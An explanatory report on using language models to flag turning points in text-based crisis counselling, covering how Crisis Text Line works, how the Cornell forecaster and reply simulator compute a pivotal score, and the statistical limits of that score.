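# Using language models to flag turning points in text-based crisis counselling

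## How text-based crisis counselling works

A turning-point flag is a notice to a crisis counsellor or their supervisor that the likely outcome of a conversation depends heavily on what the counsellor writes next. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, set out the main method for finding such moments. It gives each moment a score, which is high when the forecast outcome varies widely across the replies a counsellor might send. The three Cornell University researchers worked with Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit that answers people in distress by text message. They tested the method only on past conversations, from January 2015 to October 2020, so no counsellor in the study received a flag. They left it to future user studies to examine how flags would affect counsellors' replies or the way conversations end.

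Crisis Text Line opened in 2013. It is free, runs day and night, and takes messages in English and Spanish by SMS, WhatsApp and web chat. Crisis Text Line (2026) counted more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025, or roughly 4,100 a day, and over 12 million in the United States since its launch. According to Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends*, 2025 was its busiest year so far, and the most common subjects were relationship stress, anxiety and suicide. Nearly 45% of its US texters are under 18, and about a quarter of conversations involve thoughts of suicide, the service reports in the first issue of *Interconnected*. Contacts with the federal 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline also grew, by 23% in fiscal year 2025, according to *National Crisis and Support Hotlines*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

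### From first message to close

When someone texts Crisis Text Line, an automated message asks what the crisis is. An algorithm then estimates the texter's risk from the words of the reply and sets their place in the queue. A staff member once compared this in Caring Magazine to a hospital emergency room, which treats the worst injury first, and said that a texter's first three messages were enough to identify over 80% of those with suicidal thoughts. That figure is several years old and doesn't measure how many texters the algorithm moves up unnecessarily. Many other platforms answer in order of arrival, which can bury an urgent message under less urgent ones, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. Crisis Text Line says texters who indicate a high risk of suicide wait under a minute on average. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target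 of under five minutes for everyone else, with longer waits at busy times such as late at night.

The person who answers is a volunteer who has passed a background check and taken a free online course. Crisis Text Line now lists the course as 15 hours over two weeks; older accounts give 30 hours. Under Crisis Text Line's *Policies and Guidelines*, volunteers commit to 200 hours of service, in two-hour shifts, and must use only the techniques taught in the course, even if they have professional training in others. The student may reach someone on a first shift or someone who has taken several hundred conversations. *Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026), a later Cornell study of conversations from the same years, found that 47% of counsellors took more than 50 conversations and 23% took more than 125.

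Which of the two is a matter of chance, since the service assigns texters to counsellors at random. This is useful to researchers, because a counsellor whose conversations tend to end well has not simply picked the easier ones. It was not always so. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied data from 2013 and 2014, when counsellors still chose from the queue themselves and took the top request about 60% of the time. (Their paper leaves the service unnamed, but the Cornell researchers cite it when they describe Crisis Text Line.)

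The conversation then moves through phases, which Ana Reyes, then a manager of clinical supervision at the service, described in Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021). The counsellor gives an introduction and a notice about confidentiality, asks open questions, and names the feelings the student describes. Once there is some trust, the counsellor asks directly about thoughts of suicide and explains that everyone gets the question. Nancy Lublin, the service's founder, told Tri States Public Radio's *What We've Learned From The Data On Crisis Counseling Via Text Message* that, judging by past conversations, the best time to ask was between the eighth and the twentieth message. If the student says yes, the counsellor asks further questions to establish how immediate the danger is. The two then discuss next steps and people or habits that might help, and the counsellor may send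 a link to a national organisation. Before closing, the counsellor checks how the student feels and sums up what they have agreed.

Crisis Text Line aims to help texters become calmer by the end of the conversation, or, in its words, to move them "from a hot moment to a cool calm". It does not claim to replace therapy, and says conversations usually last 15 to 45 minutes. The experienced counsellors whom Nguyen and colleagues selected for their 2026 study averaged 45 minutes and 28 messages per conversation, with about 22 words per message. Some kinds of conversation run much longer. In *Empath* (2026), a study of texters' emotions, a sample of 100 conversations about grief averaged 56 turns.

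A supervisor follows all this on another screen. Supervisors are staff members with a master's degree in a relevant field or equivalent crisis experience. Crisis Text Line advertises the job as guiding volunteers in real time, stepping into conversations when needed and taking the lead when the risk is high. Reyes put the load at three to 20 live conversations per supervisor. Dena Trujillo, then chief executive, told Edwards (2023), in *Interview with Dena Trujillo (Crisis Text Line)*, that there was one clinician to 20 volunteers, which would come to 40 conversations if each volunteer had two open. At the upper end of either figure, a supervisor can hardly read every message as it arrives and has to choose which conversations to watch. Every conversation is overseen, but not closely, which may be why *Empath* describes the volunteers as supervised live by professionals while Nguyen and colleagues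 write of limited access to supervision and feedback. Volunteers can ask for help, but only if they notice that it is needed.

The counsellor cannot see the student's phone number or location, but the supervisor can see the number. If the student is in immediate danger and cannot agree on a plan to stay safe, the supervisor may give the number to local emergency services, which happens in fewer than 1% of conversations.

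Many conversations never reach the closing phase because the texter stops answering. The texter may have fallen asleep, lost the signal, been interrupted by a parent or found the conversation unhelpful. The counsellor cannot find out which. Under the standard protocol, the counsellor writes that they have not heard from the texter in a while and wanted to check in, or that the texter may have stepped away from the phone, and then closes the conversation. Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* (2026) forbids volunteers to close a conversation without assessing safety or following its phases. On web chat, a texter who returns to the page within 20 minutes gets the same counsellor, and after that the software closes the conversation. The Cornell researchers call it disengagement when a texter leaves before a proper close, and their method forecasts this outcome.

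### What text changes

On the phone, a counsellor hears tone, hesitation and tears. In text, Reyes said, her words have to convey what her face would in person. Some texters welcome the absence of these cues. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 39 young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service. Participants liked being able to type what they found hard to say aloud and to reword a message before sending it. They could text from a bus, or from a home where being overheard on a call would have been dangerous. Others found a voice more personal, and several complained of slow or scripted replies. One compared the experience to a customer-service chatbot. Because the sample is small and from one state, the study shows the range of reactions better than how common each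 one is.

Texters can also leave more easily. One of LaForge's participants valued being able to stop at any time without the guilt of hanging up. For the counsellor, this means a conversation can end without warning, and there is very little they can do about it. Silence is also harder to interpret. Another participant preferred text because a pause on the phone can suggest that something is wrong, whereas nobody remarks on a pause between messages. This is a relief for the texter, but a counsellor who has waited three minutes for an answer cannot tell whether the texter is choosing their words or has left.

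Text also allows a counsellor to hold several conversations at once. The average in Althoff and colleagues' data was just under two. A volunteer quoted in Crisis Text Line's *Saving Lives Before You Sleep* (2018) liked taking four at a time on busy shifts and found it stressful only at first. Counsellors at other services do this too. *CARE* (2026), a paper on software for an Israeli chatline, attributes the practice to growing traffic on crisis lines generally and notes that each conversation has its own emotional course and level of risk. Counsellors, like supervisors, therefore have limited attention to give each conversation.

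Finally, a text conversation leaves a complete, timestamped record. A supervisor can read it as it happens and advise the volunteer immediately. Trujillo said that on a phone line, that evaluation has to wait until after the call. Researchers can read the exchange as the two people saw it and measure how long a counsellor took over each reply. However, they can't tell from one conversation's timestamps what the counsellor was doing between messages, which may have been replying to someone in another chat. Such intimate records are also a liability. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reported that, after public criticism, the service stopped sharing data with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that the service's founder had spun off.

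### Language models and classifiers

The Cornell method uses two kinds of program on this record, and they do different things.

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. To produce a reply, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. If a texter has just written that they have no idea what to do, the model might give "It" a 30% chance of being the counsellor's first word, "That" a 20% chance, and thousands of other words small chances (these numbers are invented). The software can pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so one run might produce a sentence about how stuck the texter sounds, and another a question about what would help most tonight.

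The probabilities come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts a large body of existing text well. Developers can then train the model further on a narrower body of text, which is called fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on crisis conversations, the model writes replies that resemble those of counsellors. This training rewards only resemblance, so the model can produce a plausible reply that a counsellor should not send.

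A classifier takes text as input and, rather than writing a reply, returns the probability of a category its developers chose in advance, such as "this texter will leave before the close". The developers train it on past conversations whose endings they know, adjusting it until its output tends to be high for conversations the texter left early and low for the rest. For a new, unfinished conversation, it might return 0.7. If the classifier is well calibrated, the texter will leave early in about 70 of every 100 conversations that receive this score. The score comes with no explanation and doesn't show which conversations those will be.

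In the Cornell method, a language model called the simulator generates several replies that a counsellor might send at a given point, and a classifier called the forecaster estimates how the conversation would end after each one. The texter never receives these simulated replies, and the counsellor need not see them.

### Three jobs for AI in a crisis service

Crisis services can use AI for triage, as Crisis Text Line has long done. A triage error is serious because it can make someone in danger wait, but a human still answers eventually.

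Language models can also help the human counsellor. Some of these tools are used outside live conversations. An article from the Social Science Research Council expresses caution about how vendors market AI to overstretched helplines, but counts quality checks and practice simulators for new volunteers among the real benefits. Other tools work while the texter is waiting. *CARE* describes a copilot that drafts messages for the counsellor. Its developers trained it on past conversations from Sahar, a suicide-prevention chatline for Hebrew and Arabic speakers. In Interconnected, Crisis Text Line lists a model that can predict when a texter might disengage, so that supervisors can step in, but does not say that supervisors already receive its predictions.

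A language model could also replace the counsellor, so that the texter talks to software. People in crisis already write to general chatbots, which *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, a plan for a review of the research, distinguishes from crisis lines. Crisis Text Line rejects this use for its own service. In its code of conduct, it calls human-to-human connection the main premise of what it offers and bars volunteers from using outside AI tools in connection with conversations, even to draft a message. When it announced a partnership to test AI products for young people, it repeated that technology should support human connection in a crisis, not replace it (Crisis Text Line, 2026). The Cornell researchers take the same position on their later study of how counsellors improve, according to *Cornell researchers track how crisis counselors learn from difficult conversations*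 (2026).

From here on, this report covers tools that help a human counsellor, including those that flag turning points. A flagging tool has to do less than a copilot, since it only marks a moment in the conversation and leaves the wording to the counsellor.

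## Choosing an outcome and forecasting it

A moment in a conversation is pivotal only with respect to some outcome. Suppose a texter hints at being in danger, and the counsellor can either ask about it or offer sympathy. The choice might greatly affect whether the counsellor finds out how serious the danger is, but hardly affect whether the texter stays to the end. In that case, a tool built to forecast the first outcome would flag the moment, but one built to forecast the second would not. Nguyen and colleagues chose disengagement, which has the practical advantage of being visible in the transcript.

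### Labelling success and failure

The researchers counted a conversation as a failure if the counsellor's last message contained a standard phrase for checking in on a silent texter, or ended with a question the texter didn't answer. They counted it as a success if the texter said in a survey afterwards that the counsellor had been helpful.

One of these labels depends on the counsellor's wording and the other on the texter's opinion, so a conversation can easily have neither. It has no label if the texter calms down, says goodbye and ignores the survey, or if they finish the conversation but say in the survey that the counsellor was no help. The rule about unanswered questions could also mislabel a conversation, for example when a texter says they have to go and doesn't reply to a last "Will you be all right tonight?"

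Most texters ignore the survey. In the data that Althoff and colleagues studied, 15,555 of 80,885 conversations (19.2%) had an answer, and Crisis Text Line's *2022 National Summary* (2023) puts the average at about 21%. The rate is almost the same at Open Up, a text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. According to Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, 20.7% of its users answered, and 83% of those found the session helpful. In the 6,207 Open Up sessions that Fu and colleagues analysed, 28.6% of users left prematurely. With these figures, the Cornell rules would label about 17 conversations in every 100 as successes and 29 as failures, and would leave more than half without a label. (This is only a rough guide, since the survey figures and the departure rate come from different sets of sessions.)

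The forecaster learned to distinguish texters who stopped responding from those who stayed and later praised the counsellor. These groups are probably quite different, and in live use, many texters would resemble neither.

The outcome also depends on how the survey question is worded, since someone in grief might well find a counsellor helpful and feel no better. Althoff and colleagues used a question about whether the texter now felt better, the same or worse. The share who felt better ranged from 57% when the main issue was suicide to 71% when it was family.

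### What it means when a texter leaves

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a texter may disappear because their phone battery died. They describe such cases as rare but give no count.

Some people also leave because they have had enough help. *Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention*, an interview study of adults who stopped an online programme early, describes people who felt ready to leave and were content with how it ended. Others found the support so poor that they were relieved when it stopped. A course of therapy is very different from a single text conversation, but I expect texters to have both motives too.

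Frustration and fear are two further reasons. LaForge and colleagues interviewed one young adult who had texted a crisis service about four times and received much the same formula each time. Another participant's friends had warned that the 988 line would call the police straight away. This participant had looked into it and concluded that it wasn't true, but was still afraid.

That fear points to a worse problem than noisy labels. Some texters may leave when the counsellor asks directly about suicide or mentions emergency services, so a forecaster trained on disengagement could learn to treat the safety question as a bad move and a pleasant, evasive reply as a good one. The Cornell labels count a texter as a success if they chat for an hour and rate the counsellor as helpful without ever saying whether they are safe, but as a failure if they answer every safety question, agree to ring a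 sister and fall asleep before the goodbye. The harm is limited as long as flags only mark moments and the counsellor decides how to reply. It would grow if a service used the same forecasts to rank suggested replies or counsellors, because the rankings would reward keeping people talking.

Nguyen and colleagues defend the measure as narrow but clinically meaningful. A texter who leaves before becoming calmer may still be at high risk. In ongoing therapy, a bad session can be repaired the following week, but a crisis counsellor usually has only the one conversation in which to help. They also accept in the 2025 paper that more direct measures of the texter's wellbeing, including after the conversation, should be considered where a service has them.

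The Hong Kong data give this defence some support. Fu and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each user's messages as positive, neutral or negative, divided every session into five equal parts and grouped the sessions by how the mood changed. In the largest group, the mood dipped and then recovered, while in another it worsened and stayed low. Users who left prematurely had almost ten times the odds of being in the worsening group rather than the recovering one. Part of this association is probably an artefact, because if the mood in a typical session dips before it recovers, a session that breaks off halfway will look like a decline regardless of how the user felt later.

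Neither the Hong Kong team nor the Cornell team asked people how they were doing in the days after a conversation. *Young People Who Meaningfully Improve Are More Likely to Mutually Agree* provides the closest evidence, linking improvement in ongoing therapy to client and therapist agreeing to end it. It seems plausible that texters who disengage also fare worse later, but these studies don't establish that.

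### Rating the ending instead

For their 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues needed a score for every conversation, including those without a survey answer. They had gemma-2-9b-it, a small open-weight language model from Google, rate how well each conversation had ended, from 1 to 5. They gave it the last six turns of the conversation, a rubric and some human-annotated examples. High scores indicate that the texter seems supported and calmer, and low scores indicate disengagement or continued distress. Of the 148,800 conversations in the main dataset, 28% scored 1 or 2 and 52% scored 4 or 5.

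This deals with two of the problems above. A texter who says goodbye but skips the survey now gets a score, and one who stays to the end in serious distress no longer has to count as a success.

The researchers report that the model agreed with human judgement 94% of the time, but the test behind this figure was limited. One of the researchers read 50 pairs of conversations and picked the one in each pair that had ended better. The model made the same choice in 47 pairs, where guessing would have matched about 25. The two conversations in a pair always differed by at least two points, so the test shows that the model can tell a 2 from a 4 but doesn't show whether it can tell a 3 from a 4. With only 50 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 84% to 98%. Privacy rules barred outside annotators from the data, so a larger test would have been hard to arrange.

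In the same paper, the model gave a score of 3 or lower to 94% of the conversations that the older phrase rule identifies as disengaged, compared with 48% of all conversations in the main dataset. This is moderate evidence that the two measures agree. The correlation between them is 0.47, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

A more persuasive check compares scores within and between counsellors. The researchers averaged the scores for each counsellor's first 25 odd-numbered conversations and first 25 even-numbered ones. The two averages had a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.009 when the halves came from different counsellors. Because the service assigns texters at random, the scores must partly reflect something about the counsellor, not just luck or easy cases.

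Althoff and colleagues found that texters' language became more positive at the very end even of conversations that had not made them feel better, and attributed this to the convention of thanking the person who listened. A model that reads only the last six turns and treats gratitude as a sign of success could count this politeness as improvement, so its scores might partly reflect how good counsellors are at getting thanked.

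The researchers used the new rating to compare counsellors and to pick out conversations that ended badly, but they still trained their forecaster to predict whether the texter would leave. Another team could train a forecaster on the ratings, or on suicide risk, which would call for a different kind of notice.

### Training the forecaster

The forecaster is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that researchers mostly use to classify text. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 5,000 conversations, half successes and half failures. They kept these separate from the 1,000 conversations they later analysed.

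They took two precautions to keep the model from relying on shortcuts. They paired each failure with a success that had the same number of messages, because the model might otherwise have learned that short conversations end badly. They also cut the last three turns, which tend to contain the goodbye or a check-in with a silent texter. Althoff and colleagues had run into this problem in 2016. Their predictor improved markedly, to 69% accuracy, when it had the whole conversation, because it could use closing lines in which the counsellor was glad that the texter felt better. Cutting three turns may not always be enough, since an early check-in could remain if the counsellor checks in several times before giving up.

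The researchers tried eight variants of the training, and the best one used only the nearly complete conversations, without adding shorter portions as examples. In use, though, the forecaster has to give a probability after the fifth message as well as the fiftieth. This mismatch is hard to fix because each label describes a whole conversation, and nobody knows whether it was already failing at message five. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, argue that in online arguments, this kind of training biases models towards the tension of the moment and away from longer-term dynamics. A crisis forecaster with the same bias might react too strongly to one curt message.

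The forecaster reached 73% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The researchers followed the standard method in the field, which counts one prediction per conversation. The model gives a new probability of disengagement after each message. If that probability ever crosses a set threshold, the researchers count the conversation as predicted to end in disengagement, and otherwise as predicted to end well. The 73% is therefore the share of whole conversations that the model predicted correctly. It is little evidence of how accurate the probability is at any one message, and the pivotal score depends on those individual probabilities.

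### Why a forecast of 0.7 may not mean 70%

An accurate forecaster can still be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often texters leave. For example, a model that gave a 0.51 probability of leaving to every conversation the texter later left, and 0.49 to every other one, would be 100% accurate but very badly calibrated.

Even a forecaster that is well calibrated on its training sample will be wrong in a service where fewer texters leave. In the Cornell sample, half the conversations were failures because the researchers chose them that way. Take the Hong Kong rate of 28.6% as an example of a real one. The usual correction works on odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

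corrected odds = forecast odds × (0.286 / 0.714)

A forecast of 0.7 has odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.40 gives odds of 0.93, or a probability of about 0.48, so the texter is about as likely to leave as to stay. If only 10% of texters left, the same forecast would correspond to a probability of about 0.21.

The 73% accuracy is also less impressive at this rate, because predicting that nobody would ever leave would be right 71% of the time. Suppose the forecaster catches 73% of those who leave and wrongly flags 27% of those who stay (the real split between the two kinds of error may differ). Out of 1,000 conversations, it would flag about 209 in which the person leaves and 193 in which they stay, so nearly half of its warnings would be false.

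The correction also changes how far the forecasts for different replies spread out, and pivotal moments depend on that spread, not on the level of the forecasts. Suppose two replies at one moment have forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3, and two replies at another have forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9. On the balanced sample, both pairs are 0.2 apart. After the correction, the first pair is 0.10 apart and the second is 0.30 apart. A service that skipped the correction would treat the two moments as equally pivotal, so it could flag the wrong ones.

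The formula is also not enough by itself, because it assumes that the texters who stay in the real service resemble those in the training sample, which left out everyone who finished without answering the survey. It would be safer for a service to run the forecaster on an unselected batch of its own recent conversations and compare the predicted probabilities with how those conversations ended. The service would first have to decide what counts as a conversation. Fu and colleagues excluded two thirds of the sessions they extracted because these had fewer than four exchanges, and the departure rate could be quite different with those included.

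### Forecasting since 2019

Most of the technique comes from research on online arguments. Althoff and colleagues had already predicted the outcome of crisis conversations from their first 20%, but there is no way to tell when 20% of a live conversation has passed. In 2019, Jonathan Chang and Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil introduced CRAFT, a model that updated its forecast after every comment and did not need the conversation's length in advance. It forecast personal attacks, using data from discussions between Wikipedia editors and from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them.

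For several years, researchers tested new models in incompatible ways, which made progress hard to measure. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models under the same conditions. On an expanded set of 19,578 Reddit conversations, half of which ended in an attack, CRAFT was 62.8% accurate. RoBERTa-large, the model behind the crisis forecaster, reached 68.6%, and the best model, the nine-billion-parameter Gemma2, reached 71.0%. The crisis forecaster's 73% is higher, but its task was different, and the texters who vanished may have been easier to tell apart from the satisfied ones. The small gap between RoBERTa-large and Gemma2 suggests that a somewhat larger model would bring a modest gain. Much stronger models now exist, but the Cornell team could only use models that ran on their own secure servers.

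Tran and colleagues also measured whether models withdraw predictions at the right times, which accuracy does not capture. They counted the conversations in which a model first predicted an attack but had withdrawn the prediction by the end. For Gemma2, the withdrawal was correct in 8.4% of all conversations and wrong in 6.6%, so only about 56% of its withdrawals were correct. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model to detect when a reply has improved matters, though nobody has published the equivalent figure for crisis conversations.

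False alarms are the other persistent weakness. In an earlier user study of a tool that warned people about tension in their online discussions, 62% of users called false alarms a common issue. To see whether humans do better, Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers read Reddit conversations one comment at a time, deciding after each whether to raise an alert or read on. By their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of the calm conversations, against the model's 36.2%, but caught only 56% of the attacks. They seemed to sense which tense moments would pass, and did not need to see more tension than the model did before raising an alert.

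The researchers then made the software wait in a similar way. When the forecast crosses the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next comments, and the forecaster scores the conversation again with each one added. If at least eight of the ten bring the forecast back below the threshold, the system waits. This cut false alarms from 34.3% to 26.7% of calm conversations, and accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the system caught only 68.4% of the attacks instead of 76.1%. That may be acceptable on a discussion forum, but a crisis line might well prefer the extra false alarms, because a missed case is a person who may be in danger. Kim and colleagues suggest that the approach could be carefully adapted to forecast disengagement, but so far they have tested it only on past online discussions.

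## Scoring a moment by simulating the counsellor's possible replies

A forecast of 0.7 doesn't show whether the counsellor's next message can make a difference. The texter may be about to stop texting whatever the counsellor writes, or may be waiting for a particular kind of answer. To tell these cases apart, Nguyen and colleagues compare the forecasts that would follow several possible replies. They took the idea from economists who study entertainment.

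### Suspense and surprise

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, proposed that people enjoy watching sport and reading mystery novels, despite gaining nothing practical from knowing the ending, partly because of how their beliefs about the ending change. A moment has suspense if the audience's belief is about to change a lot, and surprise if it has just changed a lot. A college applicant about to open the decision letter is in suspense. If a second letter unexpectedly withdraws the offer, the applicant is surprised without having been in suspense.

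Let μ_t be the audience's belief at time t, the probability they give to one outcome, such as a win for the home side. Suspense rises with the expected value of (μ_{t+1} − μ_t)², taken over every belief the audience might hold next. Surprise rises with (μ_t − μ_{t−1})², the square of the change that just happened. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports some evidence that the suspense formula matches what people feel, based on players' behaviour in an experiment with a card game similar to blackjack.

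Nguyen and colleagues explain the distinction with chess. Before White moves, a spectator can imagine the likely moves, such as advancing a pawn or a rook, and estimate who would win after each one. The spectator feels suspense if these estimates are far apart. After the move, the spectator can only compare the new estimate with the old one, and is surprised if the difference is large.

A flag has to be based on suspense because it must reach the counsellor before they reply. Surprise corresponds to what this report calls trajectory change, which researchers can measure only after the counsellor has replied and the texter has answered. A moment can have one without the other. For example, if the counsellor sends an unremarkable reply at a suspenseful moment, the forecast may hardly change.

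Suspense is harder to calculate because it depends on things that didn't happen. In tennis, every point has two possible results, so Ely and colleagues could work out each player's chance of winning the match after either. For blackjack, they went through every card the dealer might have turned over. For the 2008 Democratic primary, they had only the daily price of a bet on Barack Obama. They could calculate surprise from the price because it showed how beliefs changed, but they couldn't calculate suspense without knowing how else beliefs might have changed.

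The transcript of a crisis conversation contains only one reply at each point, and nobody can go back and send another. The Cornell researchers use a language model to generate other replies the counsellor could have sent.

### The formula and the algorithm

The pivotal score of a moment is

PIV_k = Var[ P(outcome | u_1 … u_k, u'_{k+1}) ]

where:

- k is the number of messages so far, the latest of them from the texter;
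- u_1 … u_k are those messages;
- u'_{k+1} is a reply the counsellor might send next, with the prime (') marking it as hypothetical;
- P(outcome | …) is the forecaster's probability of the outcome, here disengagement, given the conversation so far plus that reply;
- Var is the variance of this probability across the possible replies.

Since nobody can list every possible reply, the software works with a sample of ten. Each time the texter writes, it goes through four steps:

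1. It gives the conversation so far to the simulator.
2. The simulator generates ten replies, each at most 60 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word, so this is about 45 words).
3. The software adds each reply in turn to the real conversation, and the forecaster returns a probability of disengagement for each of the ten versions.
4. The software calculates the variance of the ten probabilities.

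No step uses the counsellor's actual reply or any moment that a person has labelled as pivotal. The researchers call the method unsupervised because it doesn't need labelled pivotal moments, although its forecaster learns from conversations with labelled endings.

The simulator is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations, holding out a tenth to check its progress. Its perplexity on the held-out conversations was 5.59, meaning that predicting the next token was on average about as hard as choosing among five or six equally likely ones. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts counselling text, but it doesn't establish that ten sampled replies vary as much as replies from ten counsellors would.

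The variety of the simulated replies depends partly on a setting called temperature, which was 0.8 in this study. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. If the model gives "It" a 30% chance and "That" a 20% chance, the software picks "It" 1.5 times as often as "That" at a temperature of 1 and about 1.7 times as often at 0.8. At a temperature near zero, all ten replies would be identical and every moment would score zero. A pivotal score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores from the same models at the same settings. The researchers mostly compared the top tenth of moments with the bottom tenth.

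The formula also uses a different baseline from its source. Ely and colleagues measure how far the next belief may fall from the current one, while the pivotal score measures how far the ten forecasts fall from their own average. For a perfectly rational audience, the two are the same, because the current belief is already the average of the beliefs that might come next. A fine-tuned classifier may not be consistent in this way. Its forecast might be 0.5 after the texter's message and 0.9 after every one of the ten replies, perhaps only because the text now ends with a counsellor's message. Suspense measured from the current forecast would then be high, but the pivotal score would be zero. Zero is the better result for a flag, because the choice of reply made no difference.

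### Why different replies are not enough

Nguyen and colleagues tried a simpler baseline, which they call Range, that skips the forecaster and measures only how much the ten replies differ from one another. Another model turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Range is the average distance from the ten embeddings to their mean. The idea generalises the distinction between open questions, which can be answered in many ways, and closed ones, which have few possible answers.

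The researchers rejected Range because replies can differ widely without changing the course of the conversation. The answer to "What is your name?" could be any name, but the conversation will usually continue in the same way. Range can also be low when similar replies would have different effects. "Would you like to tell me more about that?" and "Would you like to leave that there?" share most of their words, yet a texter who has just disclosed something painful might take them very differently. Only the forecaster estimates these consequences. Counsellors took longer to reply at moments with high pivotal scores, but the researchers found no significant difference for Range.

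### A worked example

Suppose two texters have just written to the service. One can't decide whether to tell their mother what has been happening. The other has been answering in single words for some time. The simulator generates ten replies for each, and the forecaster returns these invented probabilities of disengagement:

| | Undecided texter | Texter answering in single words |
|---|---|---|
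| Forecasts | .15, .20, .25, .30, .45, .55, .70, .75, .80, .85 | .86, .88, .89, .90, .90, .90, .90, .91, .92, .94 |
| Mean | .50 | .90 |
| Variance (pivotal score) | .0635 | .00042 |
| Standard deviation | .25 | .02 |

To get the variance for the undecided texter, subtract the mean of .50 from each forecast, square the results and average them. The lowest forecast contributes (−.35)² = .1225, the next (−.30)² = .09, and so on. The ten squares add up to .635, and a tenth of that is .0635. (Some software divides by nine instead of ten, which would give .0706. This doesn't affect the ranking as long as every moment gets the same treatment.)

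The undecided texter's score is about 150 times higher, although the other texter is much more likely to leave. According to these forecasts, the undecided texter will probably stay after some of the ten replies and probably leave after others, while the other texter will probably leave after any of them. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret. The forecasts typically lie 25 percentage points from their mean for the undecided texter and two points for the other.

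### Statistical limits of the score

The limits in this part are analysis. They follow from the formula and from invented numbers, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test them.

If the ten forecasts average p, their variance can't exceed p(1 − p), a limit reached only if every forecast is 0 or 1. The limit is .25 when p is .5, .09 when p is .9, and about .02 when p is .98. A moment with an average forecast above roughly .93 could therefore never match the undecided texter's .0635. The score favours conversations with average forecasts near .5, and has little room to rise when the forecast probability that the texter will leave is close to 1. Yet even then, a reply that reduced the probability from .98 to .80 might be well worth finding.

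Ely and colleagues prove a related result about a whole story. If a rational audience knows the outcome by the end, the expected variances of all the steps add up to a fixed total, which they call a "budget of variance". For a single probability that starts at p, the total is p(1 − p). Half the conversations in the Cornell sample were failures, so p starts near .5 and the budget is about .25. An average conversation of 28 messages has around 14 counsellor replies, so if the forecasts are consistent, the average score can be no more than about .018. A single moment scoring .0635 would use about a quarter of the budget, so highly pivotal moments should be rare. A service could use the budget as a simple check on its own system, because if the scores in each conversation added up to far more than the budget on average, some of what it measured would have to be error.

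Ten replies are also a small sample. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the standard error of a variance estimated from n of them is √(2/(n − 1)) times the true variance, or 47% of it for ten forecasts. In 95% of runs, the estimate would fall between about 0.3 and 2.1 times the true value, so a moment with a true score of .02 could score anywhere from .006 to .042. Some moments would reach the top tenth only because the sampled replies happened to be unusual. Forecasts are not normally distributed, since they can't go below 0 or above 1. When they are spread as evenly as the undecided texter's, the standard error is closer to 25%.

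The estimate is much less reliable when the variance comes from one uncommon reply. Suppose nine in ten counsellors would send a reply that leaves the forecast at .96, and one in ten would send one that lowers it to .36. The true variance is .0324, which is high, but a sample of ten replies has a 35% chance of missing the uncommon one, which would make the score zero. With 100 replies, the chance of missing it would be negligible, and the score's standard error, assuming normality, would fall to 14%.

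Noise in the forecaster raises the score. An error that shifts all ten forecasts by the same amount doesn't change their variance. But a classifier's forecasts also vary with details of wording that would mean nothing to the texter, such as whether a reply begins "I'm sorry to hear that" or "Sorry to hear that". If these variations are independent from reply to reply and have a standard deviation of .05, they add about .0025 to the variance. This is small compared with the undecided texter's score, but six times the other texter's score.

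The noise probably also varies with the forecast. A classifier of this kind adds up evidence on an internal scale and then converts the total to a probability, and the conversion is steepest around .50. A change in the total that moves a forecast of .50 by five percentage points would move a forecast of .90 by less than two. Random sensitivity to wording would therefore produce higher scores when the forecast is near .50, even if the choice of reply didn't matter in any conversation. Researchers could estimate how much of the score arises this way by comparing it with p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast, which needs no simulator. If p(1 − p) predicted counsellors' behaviour just as well, the simulated replies would be adding little. The published comparison is only with Range, so this question remains open.

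### Replies the simulator would not think of

The score also depends on which replies the simulator generates. The simulator learned from what counsellors usually write, so if every usual reply would fail, the ten forecasts will agree and the score will be low, even when an unusual reply would help. Similarly, a chess spectator who doesn't see the one brilliant move that would save a position feels no more suspense than if every move lost.

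In one paraphrased example from Nguyen and colleagues' paper, a texter insists, with some irritation, on having tried everything already. This happens late in a conversation that ended badly, and the moment gets a low score. The researchers suggest that the texter was exhausted and saw no remaining solutions, which left less potential for change. That may be right, but the simulator may also have offered ten versions of the encouragement the texter had just rejected, and a counsellor who stopped looking for solutions might have done better. The score would be low in both cases. A low score is evidence that ordinary replies would all have about the same effect, which is a weaker claim than that nothing would help.

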